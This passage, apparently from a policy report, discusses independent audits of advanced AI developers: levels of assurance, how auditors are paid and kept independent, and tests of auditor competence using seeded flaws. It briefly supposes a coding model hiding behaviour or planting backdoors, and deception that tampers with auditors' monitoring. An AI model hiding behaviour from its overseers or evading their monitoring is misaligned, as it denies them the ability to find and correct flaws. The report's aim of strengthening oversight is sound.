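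Each request must state its purpose and the reasons for it, so the power is better suited to investigating a suspected fault than to a general search for hidden behaviour. Auditors may also learn little from source code without a working build environment, as the Huawei centre found. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

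At the federal level in the United States, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Those auditors may have few agreed standards to follow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standards for assessing the most advanced AI were still at an early stage and that each developer usually negotiated its own confidential contract with its evaluators.

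### What different levels of assurance cover

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit report know how much confidence it justifies:

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment, and systems outside the audit |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
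| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable straight away and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

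Levels 1 and 2 are therefore weak protection against a vendor that hides behaviour on purpose. They are more useful when an employee or a coding model has hidden the behaviour from the company, because its managers then have good reason to give the auditors what they ask for. But the saboteur may have misled the managers too, so auditors should check even an honest manager's description of the reward code.

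METR's employee-like access at Anthropic resembles level 3 in some respects. Level 3 also requires authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring over several years, and payment from someone other than the company. Each level describes the conditions of an audit, not its detection rate. Two teams could both meet level 2's requirements while one finds 80 per cent of seeded flaws and the other finds 20 per cent.

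### Who pays and who may publish

Financial auditing shows the risk of auditors depending on their clients. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The fees gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and its auditors had to examine work that its consultants had helped design.

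Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialises in auditing advanced AI could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few companies to audit. Even an auditor who takes no money may soften a report to keep access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues discuss paying for audits through insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. An insurer would have good reason to want accurate audits, since it would pay for the damage from undetected flaws. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose between them.

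In Bova's evolutionary model, paying auditors only for catching offenders backfires. A competent auditor spends 1 unit more than a poor one, because good tools and staff are expensive. If companies behave safely whenever their auditor is competent, the competent auditor catches nobody and ends up with −1, while the poor one misses every offender and ends up with 0. A larger reward does not help, because neither auditor ever collects it.

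If the government instead pays every auditor *g* and takes it back from those who miss an unsafe company, a competent auditor nets *g* − 1 and an incompetent one nets 0. Competence therefore pays better whenever *g* exceeds 1, and the model sets *g* at 1.2. A much larger payment leads to too much auditing where risks are low, and adding rewards for catching unsafe companies makes the scheme less effective.

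This arrangement works only if the government learns what auditors missed. A dormant backdoor causes no incident, so an auditor who overlooked it would keep the money. Whoever pays for an audit could therefore plant flaws in the code and withhold part of the fee if the auditors miss too many.

Who controls publication matters as much as who pays. A company can legitimately delay a report that reveals the location of a backdoor it has not yet fixed, and a fixed deadline would prevent the delay from becoming indefinite. The company has much less reason to remove a statement of what the auditors could not examine. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

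Auditors who share an office with developers for months may also become less suspicious of them, just as the Pvote reviewers found it easy to trust a friendly author. Moving auditors between companies would reduce this risk, but each new auditor would have to learn how the company works.

### Evidence that an auditor is competent

Auditors with access and independence still need to be able to recognise a flaw. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, responded to the METR arrangement by saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

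Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with separate endorsements for specialities such as information security. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to inspect auditors' work. One method of inspection is to give a second team the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. This would expose careless work, but two teams that pass every codebase would also agree, so agreement alone does not show that either team is competent.

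A test with seeded flaws provides more direct evidence. Suppose an examiner gives a team 20 pieces of code with hidden flaws and 20 sound ones. To pass, the team has to identify at least 14 of the flaws and flag no more than four sound pieces. If the pieces are independent of one another, the test separates good teams from mediocre ones fairly well:

| Requirement | Good team | Mediocre team |
|---|---|---|
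| Identify at least 14 of 20 flaws | 91% chance, with a true detection rate of 80% | 6% chance, with a true detection rate of 50% |
| Flag at most 4 of 20 sound pieces | 96% chance, with a true false alarm rate of 10% | 5% chance, with a true false alarm rate of 40% |

The test code should resemble the client's, because a team that is good at finding stolen passwords may be poor at finding a biased safety test. The examiner should also test the whole team with its usual AI tools, and repeat the test when the tools change.

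A competent auditor must also be willing to withhold a clean report. Financial auditors may qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client prevents them from seeing what they need, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. If a flaw is found after a clean report, investigators can check whether the auditors said they had looked for it. A public record of the flaws auditors missed would help clients choose among them, but it would take years to build and would not include flaws that nobody found.
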